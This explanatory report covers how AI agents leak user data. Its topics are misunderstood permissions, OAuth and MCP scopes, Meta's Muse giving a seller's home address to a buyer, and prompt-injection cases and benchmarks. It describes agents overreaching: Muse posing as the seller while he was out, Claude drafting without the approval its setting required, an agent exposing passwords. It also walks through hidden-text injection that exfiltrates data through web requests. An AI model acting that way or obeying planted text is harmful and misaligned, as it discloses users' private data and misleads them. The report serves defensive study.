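# Data leaks through AI agents whose permissions users misunderstand

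## How AI agents get access to data, and how data gets out

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions on a user's behalf by calling tools, which are single operations such as reading a message or sending a file. People give agents permission to use their mail, calendars and documents so that the agents can book a flight or answer a letter with little supervision. Data can leak when a permission allows more than the user thought. Sometimes no attacker is involved. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites a Guardian report that Meta's agent Muse gave out its user's home address without permission and a buyer went to the house. An outsider can also steer an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

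### The loop

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual parts of an agent: a language model, a system prompt that defines the agent's job, a memory that stores past interactions and user data, and a set of tools. The model only produces text, so to act, it writes a tool's name and inputs. Ordinary software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then picks another tool or stops.

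Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the agent's application first requests a list of tools from the service's server, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The model selects a tool, and the application sends the call and returns the result to the model. The standard describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can call one without the user naming it. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but leaves the design of that step to the application's developer.

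A connector is a package of such tools for one service. According to Anthropic's *Gmail* page, the connector that links Gmail to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, includes tools for searching threads, opening messages, creating drafts and filters, and forwarding and sending messages. A user who adds "Gmail" gets all the tools in the package.

Suppose an assistant can read and send mail and search the web. Its user is planning a party, and a venue has written to ask whether the date is the 14th or the 21st. The user asks the assistant to answer the venue's question about the date. The mailbox also contains a medical letter about an operation on the 12th.

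The assistant searches for the venue's name and opens the thread. The thread doesn't settle the date, so the assistant searches the mailbox for both dates and the days around them, which also turns up the medical letter. It then writes to the venue that the 21st would be better, since the 14th is too soon after the surgery. Each step was sensible, and the reply is polite and correct, but it discloses the surgery to the venue manager.

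### From a click to a token

The user must first connect the mailbox. Under Anthropic's instructions for Claude, the user opens the directory of connectors, selects Gmail, presses Connect, signs in to Google, and grants the requested permissions. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets an application act in someone's account without being given the password.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how an agent gets access to a service. The application contacts the service's server without credentials and receives an error, which can list the access the server requires. The application then opens a browser page at an authorization server. For Gmail, the user sees Google's consent screen at this point, which describes the OAuth scopes (named bundles of access rights) that the application wants. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back with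 a code. The application exchanges the code for an access token, a string that it attaches to every later request as proof of the grant. It may also receive a refresh token, which lets it obtain new access tokens without taking the user back to the consent screen.

From then on, the server checks only that the token is valid, that it is meant for this server, and that its scopes cover the operation. If so, the agent can call the tool. A token that covers reading mail lets the agent read every message within its scope for any purpose, because the token contains nothing about the party or the venue.

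Scopes are coarse. Google's list for Gmail has one scope for viewing messages and settings, one for sending, one for managing drafts and sending, and one for reading, composing and sending. No scope covers drafts without sending, so an application that only needs to write drafts must also request permission to send them. A few scopes for Gmail add-ons limit access to the times when the add-on is in use, but no scope on the list limits access to one correspondent or subject.

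Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that works, and the MCP specification recommends that applications request only the scopes they need. But under the specification, if the server does not name the scopes it requires, the application requests every scope the server lists as supported. That list is meant to be the minimum for basic functions, but whether it is depends on the people who run the server.

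Some access involves no scopes. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a connector that runs on the user's own computer typically takes its credentials from that computer's environment. Access through a browser agent also involves no scopes. ChatGPT's agent mode controls a remote browser, and when Michael and Roesner tried it in May and June 2026, they found no way to set permissions for that browser. The agent reached Gmail through it with no permission step.

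The maker of an agent usually adds its own settings on top of the scopes. In Claude, users can set a connector's write and delete tools to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". "Always allow" is a standing permission, which covers future actions without asking again. "Needs approval" is supposed to produce a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny an action while the agent works. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks before it sends or forwards an email or shares a file. In Auto mode, these actions can run without asking unless an automated check flags them as risky, and the check can miss some risky actions. These settings restrict the agent inside Anthropic's product but don't reduce the access the token grants.

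### Asked, believed, granted, done

Much of the confusion about leaks arises because people often use "permission" to mean several things at once. The party example shows how these meanings differ, assuming the user agreed to the scope for reading, composing and sending mail.

| | In the party example |
|---|---|
| What the user asked for | An answer to the venue about the date |
| What the user believes the grant covers | Reading the venue's message and replying to it |
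| What the service granted | Reading any message in the mailbox and sending mail to any address |
| What the agent does | Reads the medical letter as well and mentions the surgery in the reply |

The misunderstanding starts at the consent screen, where users can grant an agent more access than they realize. An earlier version of the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) required that users "explicitly consent to and understand" all data access and operations. An application can obtain consent and keep a token to prove it, but the token doesn't show that the user understood. For example, Google's consent screen for Claude's Gmail connector already mentioned sending mail when Fyxer, a company that sells an email assistant, noted in July 2026 that Anthropic had not switched sending on. A user who had learned from experience that Claude could not send mail was correct, but might not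 have realized that they had given it permission to. That permission began to matter in August, when the connector gained the ability to send, as Schoon reported in *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*.

Settings can mislead in the same way. With "Needs approval" selected, Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking, and the logged call was tagged as requiring no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. Nothing leaked, because a draft stays in the mailbox, and they could observe the product only from outside. Still, a user who reads "Needs approval" will expect to give that approval themselves. Michael and Roesner also cite a survey of 18 web agents that found a mismatch between the authorizations users select and the broader ones that take effect.

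An agent can also overreach, meaning that it acts outside the user's request, whether or not its permissions allow the action. Where overreach starts is sometimes a matter of judgement. Searching the mailbox for a date was arguably part of the errand, but telling the venue about the surgery was not. Wu and colleagues give three sources of mismatch between what the user asked for and what the agent does: an untrustworthy component influences the model, the model makes a mistake, or the user disagrees with what the agent did. The last can happen even when every component works as its makers intended, because people differ over whether they would mind the venue knowing.

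### Ways out

A leak requires both data that the agent can read and an outbound channel, which is any action by which data can leave. In April 2026 Anthropic described its Gmail connector as able to read and search mail but not to create, send or modify it. Such a connector provides no outbound channel by itself, but an agent that also searches the web through another connector has one. The user may have approved the two connectors weeks apart and seen nothing alarming in either. Google's list of scopes puts reading mail in its most restricted class and sending mail one class lower, but the list doesn't account for the risk of combining a scope with another company's tool.

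An AI agent can send data out by email or, less obviously, through web requests, which most people think of only as a way to fetch something. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a page also sends the site the full address, which sites commonly log. Text added to the end of the address can include a name, a document title or a line from an email. Loading an embedded image or previewing a link also sends a request in the background, without opening a page the user can see. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025), a round-up of security flaws in AI products, adds command-line programs that fetch web pages and anything that triggers a lookup of a site's name, since the name itself can contain the data.

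An assistant can also leak data through its search queries. If it searches for venues with step-free access for someone recovering from hip surgery, the search company learns about the surgery. OpenAI applies its check for outgoing conversation data to searches in Deep Research, and to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser.

Tool calls can also leak data, because whoever operates the tool receives the inputs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a travel tool, malicious or merely buggy, that directs the agent to include a passport number when booking a domestic flight. Similarly, if a tool's description calls for "relevant" user data, the model may interpret that more broadly than the developer meant and send details the booking doesn't require.

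Shared spaces are harder to spot because the agent may appear to be writing in the user's own files. Claude's Google connectors can share documents and manage the guest list of a calendar event. Everyone with access to a shared document can read what an agent adds to it, and anyone can read what it adds to a public post. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a company chat channel. Because the agent works with the officer's access, its answers can disclose salary data that most members of the channel aren't allowed to see. OAuth does little to prevent this because it is designed for an application to act for one person, and agents have no standard way to use only the permissions that everyone in the channel shares.

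Data exfiltration here means any movement of data to a recipient the user did not intend, with or without an attacker. In security writing the term usually suggests theft, but the MCP specification also applies it to accidents. It advises applications to show users a tool's inputs before the call, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". The broader meaning also fits the definition of privacy in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, as the ability to decide "whether, when, and to whom" information is released.

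The definition therefore covers disclosures that the settings allowed. The officer's agent broke no rule of the system, and neither did the party assistant. If allowed disclosures did not count as leaks, granting an agent broader permissions would reduce the number of leaks by definition, and a disclosure that resulted from a misunderstood consent screen would never count. However, leaks in this broad sense are harder to count than break-ins, because a log can show that a message was sent and who received it, but the user's intention has to be inferred or asked about.

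### The confused deputy and least privilege

Programs had too much authority, and misused it, before language models existed. The standard account of such misuse is Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a system directory. The compiler collected statistics on its own use, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to the file because of its licence, and the billing information was lost.

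The user had no right to overwrite the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. In Hardy's words, "the compiler serves two masters and carries some authority from each", and it had no way to keep the two apart. A program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party is called a confused deputy. Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write in the system directory, but someone might have a legitimate reason to put output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not have passed one to the compiler.

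An agent with a mailbox token is in a similar position. Suppose the venue's email had also asked, for the caterers' sake, whether anyone in the party had a health condition. If the agent opens the medical letter and sends the answer, it has used the user's access to serve the venue's request, though nobody meant any harm. The agent is also worse placed than the compiler, which received the file name separately from its own code, because a language model takes in both the user's request and the venue's email as text. Michael and Roesner count this mixing of instructions with data among the things agents cannot avoid.

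The principle of least privilege, which also goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder, limits how much authority can be misused. Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) reproduces their statement that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The first benefit they named was limiting the damage from "an accident or error", which applies even when there is no attacker. For the party errand, the least set might be the right to read one thread, look up one date and reply to one address. Gmail's scopes cannot be set that narrowly, and the user's request did not specify those limits either.

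Wu and colleagues also point out that an agent can use a tool or file only if it knows it exists, so developers often give agents unrestrained access, including to things the task does not require. It may not be clear what the task requires until the agent has started work. In the party example, nobody could have known beforehand which message would settle the date.

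## Leaks in which no attacker took part

In September 2026, Meta's personal agent, Muse, gave a stranger the home address of Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard. The stranger went to the building to buy it. Nobody had tampered with the agent. Robb had typed in the address himself and allowed Muse to answer messages for him. He and Meta then disagreed about what that permission should have covered.

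### The keyboard sale

Robb, a content creator in Toronto, reviews consumer technology, so he was familiar with such products. According to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), he tried Muse as an experiment, to avoid some bargaining. The fullest account of what followed is Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's report of 28 September.

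On 24 September Robb entered his address as the pickup location for a keyboard he had listed on Facebook Marketplace. When he asked Muse to handle his Marketplace messages, he saw two options, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always". He chose "Allow Always", which created a standing permission. He later wrote that he had done so "thinking it would still send approvals to accept offers later down the line".

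That Saturday a buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse replied at once that it was, agreed on a price and sent him the address. Several hours later Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was there. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. Usman gave up after 20 minutes, and an hour later Muse apologized to him for being "tied up". Usman told the Guardian that he had thought he was writing to Robb the whole time.

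Robb says he received no notice of the offer, the sale or the visit. Sood (2026) reports in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that he found out afterwards, when Muse told him. Meta advertises a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do, but a record helps only if the user looks at it in time. Hours passed between the message and the visit, so a notification could have prevented the visit, though not the disclosure.

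### How the message could pass Muse's own check

Meta had built a safeguard for Muse's outgoing actions. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a private computer in Meta's cloud. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, a separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that Sentinel allows each action Muse proposes, blocks it or refers it to the user.

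According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorizes the action and asks the user only if it finds none. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which built Muse, said the agent can't override Sentinel.

A check like this can stop an agent from doing something its user never allowed, but it protects users much less when they have allowed more than they realized. "Allow Always" probably created a policy covering Marketplace replies. The message containing Robb's address was such a reply, so Sentinel would have matched it to that policy and let it through without asking him. This is an inference from the general description of Sentinel, and Meta may have built the Marketplace permission differently.

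A test Robb ran afterwards fits this inference. He told Muse to stop sharing his address and had friends write to it to see whether it would comply. He says five people still received the address. The model evidently failed to follow the instruction. If the instruction also left the standing permission unchanged, there was no reason for Sentinel to stop the replies.

A check that could catch the address would have to consider a message's content and recipient, as well as the tool that sends it. Most Marketplace replies are harmless, such as "Yep still available!", and a seller who had to approve every one would gain little from having an agent. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorized them. But the permission that covered the harmless replies apparently also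 covered sending the address.

Meta treats spending money more strictly than disclosing information. When Muse launched in the UK in November, the company said that each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already linked a shop or stored payment details, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Yet a bad purchase is often easier to undo than a disclosure, such as Usman learning where Robb lived. Muse can pay with a one-time card number, and the payment service offers free returns on eligible purchases.

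### Did Robb authorize it?

David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Superintelligence Labs, gave Meta's first public reply. He offered to help find out what had happened and said that in similar reports Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". As Sood observed at the time, this did not explain Robb's case, and Robb's screenshots couldn't show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

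By October the dispute had narrowed. Singleton said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). After going through the activity with Meta, Robb said he had learned that the standing permission covered a reply template containing his address. He objected that the permission let Muse share the address and arrange a visit without asking him to confirm.

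Meta's finding concerns what the settings allowed, while Robb's complaint concerns what he believed he had allowed, so both can be right. Robb had no reason to hide the address from every buyer, since someone would eventually need it for the pickup. But he says he expected to approve an offer first, which would have let him decide who got the address and when. Usman received it without that decision, so the disclosure counts as a leak in the sense used here even if every control worked as Meta intended.

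Muse wrote to Robb that he had supplied the pickup location and "separately approved automatic replies", and that it had "incorrectly treated those two things as permission" to put the address in its messages. "I never asked for consent," it added. This explanation is weak evidence of why Muse shared the address, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of an earlier action without access to what caused it.

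The explanation is also hard to reconcile with Robb's later account of the template. If the set-up process put the address into a template, the product had combined the two grants before any buyer wrote, and a better model might have sent the same message. If the model combined them while writing to Usman, a clearer permission prompt would help users understand the risk but wouldn't correct the model's error. Robb says Meta told him it would make the prompt clearer, which suggests Meta saw a problem with the wording but doesn't show which account is correct.

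### What people misunderstand about a permission

Robb was selling one keyboard, but the permission he gave covered all his future Marketplace messages. A seller could easily read "always" as "for the rest of this sale". Muse's permissions can be limited to a task, a transaction or a period of time, according to Axios, but the prompt Robb describes offered only single-use or permanent permission.

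Even a short-lived permission can expose years of data. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card can read the card's entire transaction history within seconds. Withdrawing the access later doesn't remove what the agent has already seen. Similarly, users of dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, can stop the agents from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete the information the agents have already received.

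People also misjudge how much a permission covers. Robb thought of replying as answering enquiries, but in its replies Muse also accepted a price, gave out a location and claimed that Robb was at home. Arntz (2026) warns in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit its user to a meeting. Arntz writes for Malwarebytes, which sells security software, but the warning matches what Robb described.

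Meta's launch material could support either reading of Robb's permission. Meta advertised that Muse could negotiate for people, which suggests that bargaining was part of its job. But Meta also promised that Muse would ask for approval before steps such as sending an email or making a purchase, so a seller might reasonably assume that it would also ask before agreeing to a sale.

The same uncertainty applies to reading. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* describes a report that Muse opened a technology columnist's Messages app and read his messages without explicit permission. Reading them didn't by itself disclose them to another person, but private messages in the text a model works from can appear in what it writes, as the medical letter did in the party example.

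Two permissions can also allow something that neither allows alone. Robb chose to include his address in the sale's set-up and to turn on automatic replies, both reasonable choices for someone selling a keyboard. Without automatic replies, the address would have stayed in the set-up until he approved a message containing it. If he had left the address out, the automatic replies could have agreed on a price but could not have sent anyone to his door. In the earlier example, the mailbox and web-search connectors involved tools from different companies, which might explain why nobody warned the user about combining them. Robb was still surprised by what his two choices allowed together, even though Meta owns both Muse and Marketplace.

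An agent usually gets its access from its user, who may overlook how much they are passing on. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, compared using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". Giving the agent a small task doesn't reduce its access. In one case, a coding agent exposed passwords after failing to find a configuration file. An agent trying to get around a routine obstacle like a missing file can use any access it has inherited, including access to secrets unrelated to the task.

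Inherited access causes a different problem when several people use the same agent. The chief financial officer in the earlier example may understand that the assistant can read salary files but overlook who will see its answers. Asking the officer to approve access to the files would reveal this problem only if the request also said who would see the answers.

Robb's permission had the same gap because it let Muse reply to anyone who wrote to him. Arntz advises users to check exactly who can receive what an agent produces, because "anyone who messages me" is a much larger group than "people I approve". A label on the address could make that distinction by listing who may read it, but Robb's choice between "One Time" and "Always" controlled only how often Muse could act.

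Because Meta owns Marketplace, Muse and Messenger, he had also wrongly assumed that recipients would see that Muse had written the messages. "It's almost imitating me," he said. A label might have prompted Usman to check that Robb knew about the visit before setting out with his family, though it would not have kept the address private.

The company that runs the agent can also receive users' data. Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. Its policies forbid it to look inside a user's virtual machine, but SiliconANGLE reports that Singleton acknowledged it technically could. Meta has said it will offer a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds. Whether any of this is a leak depends on what the user understood when signing up, and someone deciding whether Muse may answer a buyer is probably not thinking about Meta.

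### How common such leaks are

Incidents like Robb's are weak evidence of how often such leaks happen. Muse reportedly had 3 million downloads in its first week, and Singleton mentioned similar reports without saying how many. Many disclosures also probably go unreported. Robb's became news because a buyer travelled to his home and found nobody there. If Usman had received the address and lost interest in the keyboard, Robb might never have noticed.

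Simulations can reveal disclosures that users would miss. In November 2026 Cyberhaven, which sells data protection, reported disclosures in 87 of 100 simulated tasks. The company benefits if such leaks seem common, and the result depends heavily on which tasks it chose and what it counted as a disclosure. The figure therefore doesn't show how often agents leak data in everyday tasks.

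## Leaks caused by an outsider's hidden instructions

Usman did nothing to get Robb's address from Muse, but an outsider who wants a user's data can put instructions for the agent in something it will read, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. This is called prompt injection. If it works, the agent becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and uses the user's access for the outsider's purpose. The outsider needs no password because the agent is already signed in.

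### Why models confuse data with instructions

When an agent opens an email, the model receives the message in the same sequence as the system prompt, the user's request and earlier tool results. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but that they will do so no matter who wrote the instructions.

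Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. A carelessly built site inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can change what the database does. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models offer no equivalent because they lack "a formal way to distinguish instructions from data" (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024). Developers can label each part of the text by its origin and train the model to prioritize the user's words over a web page's. This makes the model less likely to obey planted text but doesn't guarantee that it won't, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until something works.

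An agent that ignored every instruction the user didn't write would be much less useful. The venue's email might ask for the number of guests by Friday, and a user who says "answer the venue" wants the agent to handle that request. A malicious request can look just the same, so the agent has to infer from a one-line instruction which actions the user would want.

### The lethal trifecta

Planted instructions can cause a leak only if the agent has something to leak and a way to send it. Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker can expose the model to. Avoiding the trifecta would not prevent every leak, because it describes only leaks that an attacker causes. Robb's address, for example, leaked without any planted instructions.

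Users can assemble the trifecta without noticing, by approving connectors that each look harmless, such as the mailbox and web-search connectors in the earlier example. The mailbox connector supplies two of the three parts, because a mailbox holds private mail and accepts messages from anyone who knows the address. Web search supplies the third. Willison partly blames MCP, which encourages people to mix tools from different sources.

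In the party example, suppose a stranger learns where the party will be and sends the user an email that mentions the venue. The email also contains instructions for any AI assistant that opens it, written in white type on a white background below a paragraph about parking. The user asks the assistant to answer the venue's question about the date. The assistant searches the mailbox for the venue's name, finds both the real enquiry and the stranger's email, and opens them. If it treats the hidden text as part of its task, it searches for medical letters, finds the one about the operation, and opens a page on the stranger's website, using an address that includes the details. The stranger reads them in the site's log. The assistant then answers the venue's question correctly.

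The user sees the answer and has no reason to look further. Google's server doesn't block the assistant, because the token covers reading mail. If the user had set sending mail to "Needs approval", the assistant would have asked the user to approve the harmless reply to the venue, but the web request would still have leaked the surgery details.

### Four documented cases

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organization's mail and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how an outsider could use a single email to make Copilot send out internal data, despite several protections that included a classifier for injected instructions. The attack worked without the recipient clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, it could reach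 any data in Copilot's context, the material the model is working from.

Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* points to Copilot's default settings, so employees could be at risk without making a careless choice. A better-informed organization could have limited the damage by keeping its most sensitive files out of Copilot's reach. But employees could not have known that a stranger's email would get past Microsoft's filters and steer the assistant.

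In the second case, ForcedLeak, the company using the agent had more control. Salesforce's Agentforce runs agents on a company's customer records. Salesforce also provides a web form where visitors to the company's site can leave an enquiry, which becomes a sales lead in those records. Noma Security discovered that an outsider could hide instructions in the form. The Hacker News (2025) reported that when Agentforce processed the enquiry, it carried out the hidden instructions along with the legitimate ones. It looked up sensitive information about leads and sent it to the attacker's domain through a request for an image.

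Salesforce's list of web domains that its pages could contact included an expired domain, which an attacker could take over to receive the data. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and tightened its controls on 8 September. It secured the domain again and, according to its statement in Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* (2025), stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. By reviewing its own set-up, a company using Agentforce could have noticed that strangers could write text for an agent with access to customer records, and kept other customers' details away from the agent that handled new enquiries. It had no practical way to know that a domain on Salesforce's list had expired.

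In the third case, a single connector contained the whole trifecta. Programmers keep code on GitHub in repositories, some private and some open to everyone. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Willison explains that GitHub's official MCP connector could read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. An attacker could therefore file an issue whose text led the agent to copy private material into a pull request. A well-informed user could have prevented this by giving the agent access only to the public repository. To spot the attack, the user would have had to read each issue before the agent did, which would have removed much of the reason for using an agent. Blocking pull requests would also disrupt ordinary programming work.

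Coding agents also read the open web. The security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool, using a web page presented as a guide for developers. Willison relays that the page's hidden text could make the agent collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and leak them by visiting a malicious site. The user could have kept credentials out of the workspace, but checking the page first would probably not have helped, because the instructions were in type too small to notice.

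Willison reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all the such flaws he had collected, usually by blocking the route by which data left. Salesforce's fix was of this type. The model may still follow the planted text, but the data has one less way out. Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI added a similar protection to ChatGPT, which now either shows the user what it is about to send to an outside site and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. These fixes work within one company's product, but they do much less for someone who has connected one company's mailbox to another's search tool. Willison advises such users to avoid the combination altogether.

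### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

Researchers publish attacks that worked, so these cases can't show how often an injection succeeds. AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, measures this in simulations of the messaging service Slack, a travel agency, a bank, and an office workspace with mail, calendar and files. It uses invented data and gives the agents 74 tools.

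They then wrote 97 tasks a user might give the agent, such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill, and 27 goals for an attacker, such as having the agent email a security code to an outside address. They paired every task with every goal in the same setting. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 combinations, and the four settings together have 629. By June 2026 the benchmark had grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

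Each test places the attack in text that an outsider could plausibly write and that the agent will read while doing the user's task, such as the body of an email. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks whether it completed the task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

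The benchmark uses three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of combinations of user task and attack in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those combinations in which the attacker achieves their goal. A low attack success rate means little without the other two measures, since an agent that does nothing never leaks data. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. One likely reason is that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection worked. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a separate attack detector reduced this to 8%.

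Those results are now dated, but researchers still use AgentDojo. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it to examine whether comparisons between models hold up when the attack comes by a different route. The benchmark can miss some leaks because it checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. An assistant that answered the venue correctly but mentioned the surgery unprompted could therefore pass.

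### How often attacks succeed now

Developers now publish results of prompt injection tests on their own models. OpenAI separates "direct" injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, from "indirect" injection, in which the instructions come from third-party content. Only the indirect kind concerns these leaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training. It also gives results on 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in hijacking agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, report on one such contest.

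*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) is the source of a figure also added to the table for GPT-6 Sol, a model from the same family as Astra. The table also includes older results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat took from that model's February system card.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 1 | 3.77% |
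| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 1 | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect injection test | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer by its screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

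The tests differ too much to rank the companies. Even for one model, the result depends on the setting. Opus 4.6, for example, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, whose system card appeared in November 2026, so Astra's figures are already for an earlier model.

In June 2025 Willison wrote that there was a "very good chance" a model would obey a malicious web page. That is no longer true for a single attempt against Astra, but on OpenAI's figures, attacks succeed about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against Astra. Someone connecting a mailbox is unlikely to know that the choice of model matters so much.

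An attacker who tries many times can be likely to succeed even if each attempt rarely works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Astra's rate of 0.21%, that chance is 19% after 100 attempts, 50% after 330 and 88% after 1,000. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, it passes 50% after 24 attempts.

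Real attempts aren't independent, as the results for Opus 4.6 show. With a 17.8% chance of success per attempt, the formula predicts a 98% chance of at least one success within 20 attempts, yet the measured rate without safeguards was 78.6% after 200. Some scenarios evidently resist almost every attack, while others fail quickly. The formula can therefore overstate the danger to a particular set-up, but it can also understate it because attackers learn from their failures.

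Attempts also take little effort. OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. An attacker can subscribe to the same assistant as the victim, practise on their own account and send only the version that worked. That one email may be far more likely to succeed than the published average suggests.

An attacker who doesn't care whose data they get can send the same email to many people. If the 0.21% rate applied, an email read by 10,000 assistants would succeed against 21 of them on average. The actual number could be zero or far higher, because those assistants run the same model and would tend to fail on the same text. Every case in the published tests contains an attack, so the rates don't measure what share of ordinary emails cause leaks.

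An agent that resists injection can still leak data. OpenAI also tested Astra on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and the model sent data where it shouldn't have in 4.3% of the relevant cases. OpenAI then added the policy its customers get by default, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy cut the rate from 14.1% to 8.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's rate stayed about the same, at 4.5%.

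## The view that users should decide, action by action or by rule

The default policy OpenAI gives its customers has the model stop and ask the user in some situations. Some security researchers would have users decide much more of what an agent may do, either action by action or through rules set beforehand. They argue that whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the person and the situation, and that only the user knows enough about both.

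Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except a recognized airline's. A company could apply this rule to all its customers, but the rule would get in the way of someone who books through a specialist travel service, and it wouldn't satisfy someone who never wants an agent to share a passport number.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that better models won't remove this difficulty, because requests often omit the facts that matter. "Answer the venue" doesn't indicate whether the venue's manager is a stranger or the user's sister. A user who approves an action or writes a rule states their wishes directly. No second model has to infer those wishes, so an outsider can't distort the inference with planted text.

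The argument is weaker for facts the agent could look up. An agent that can read the whole mailbox may well learn that the manager is the user's sister. It is less likely to learn whether the user minds the sister knowing about the operation, because people rarely write that down.

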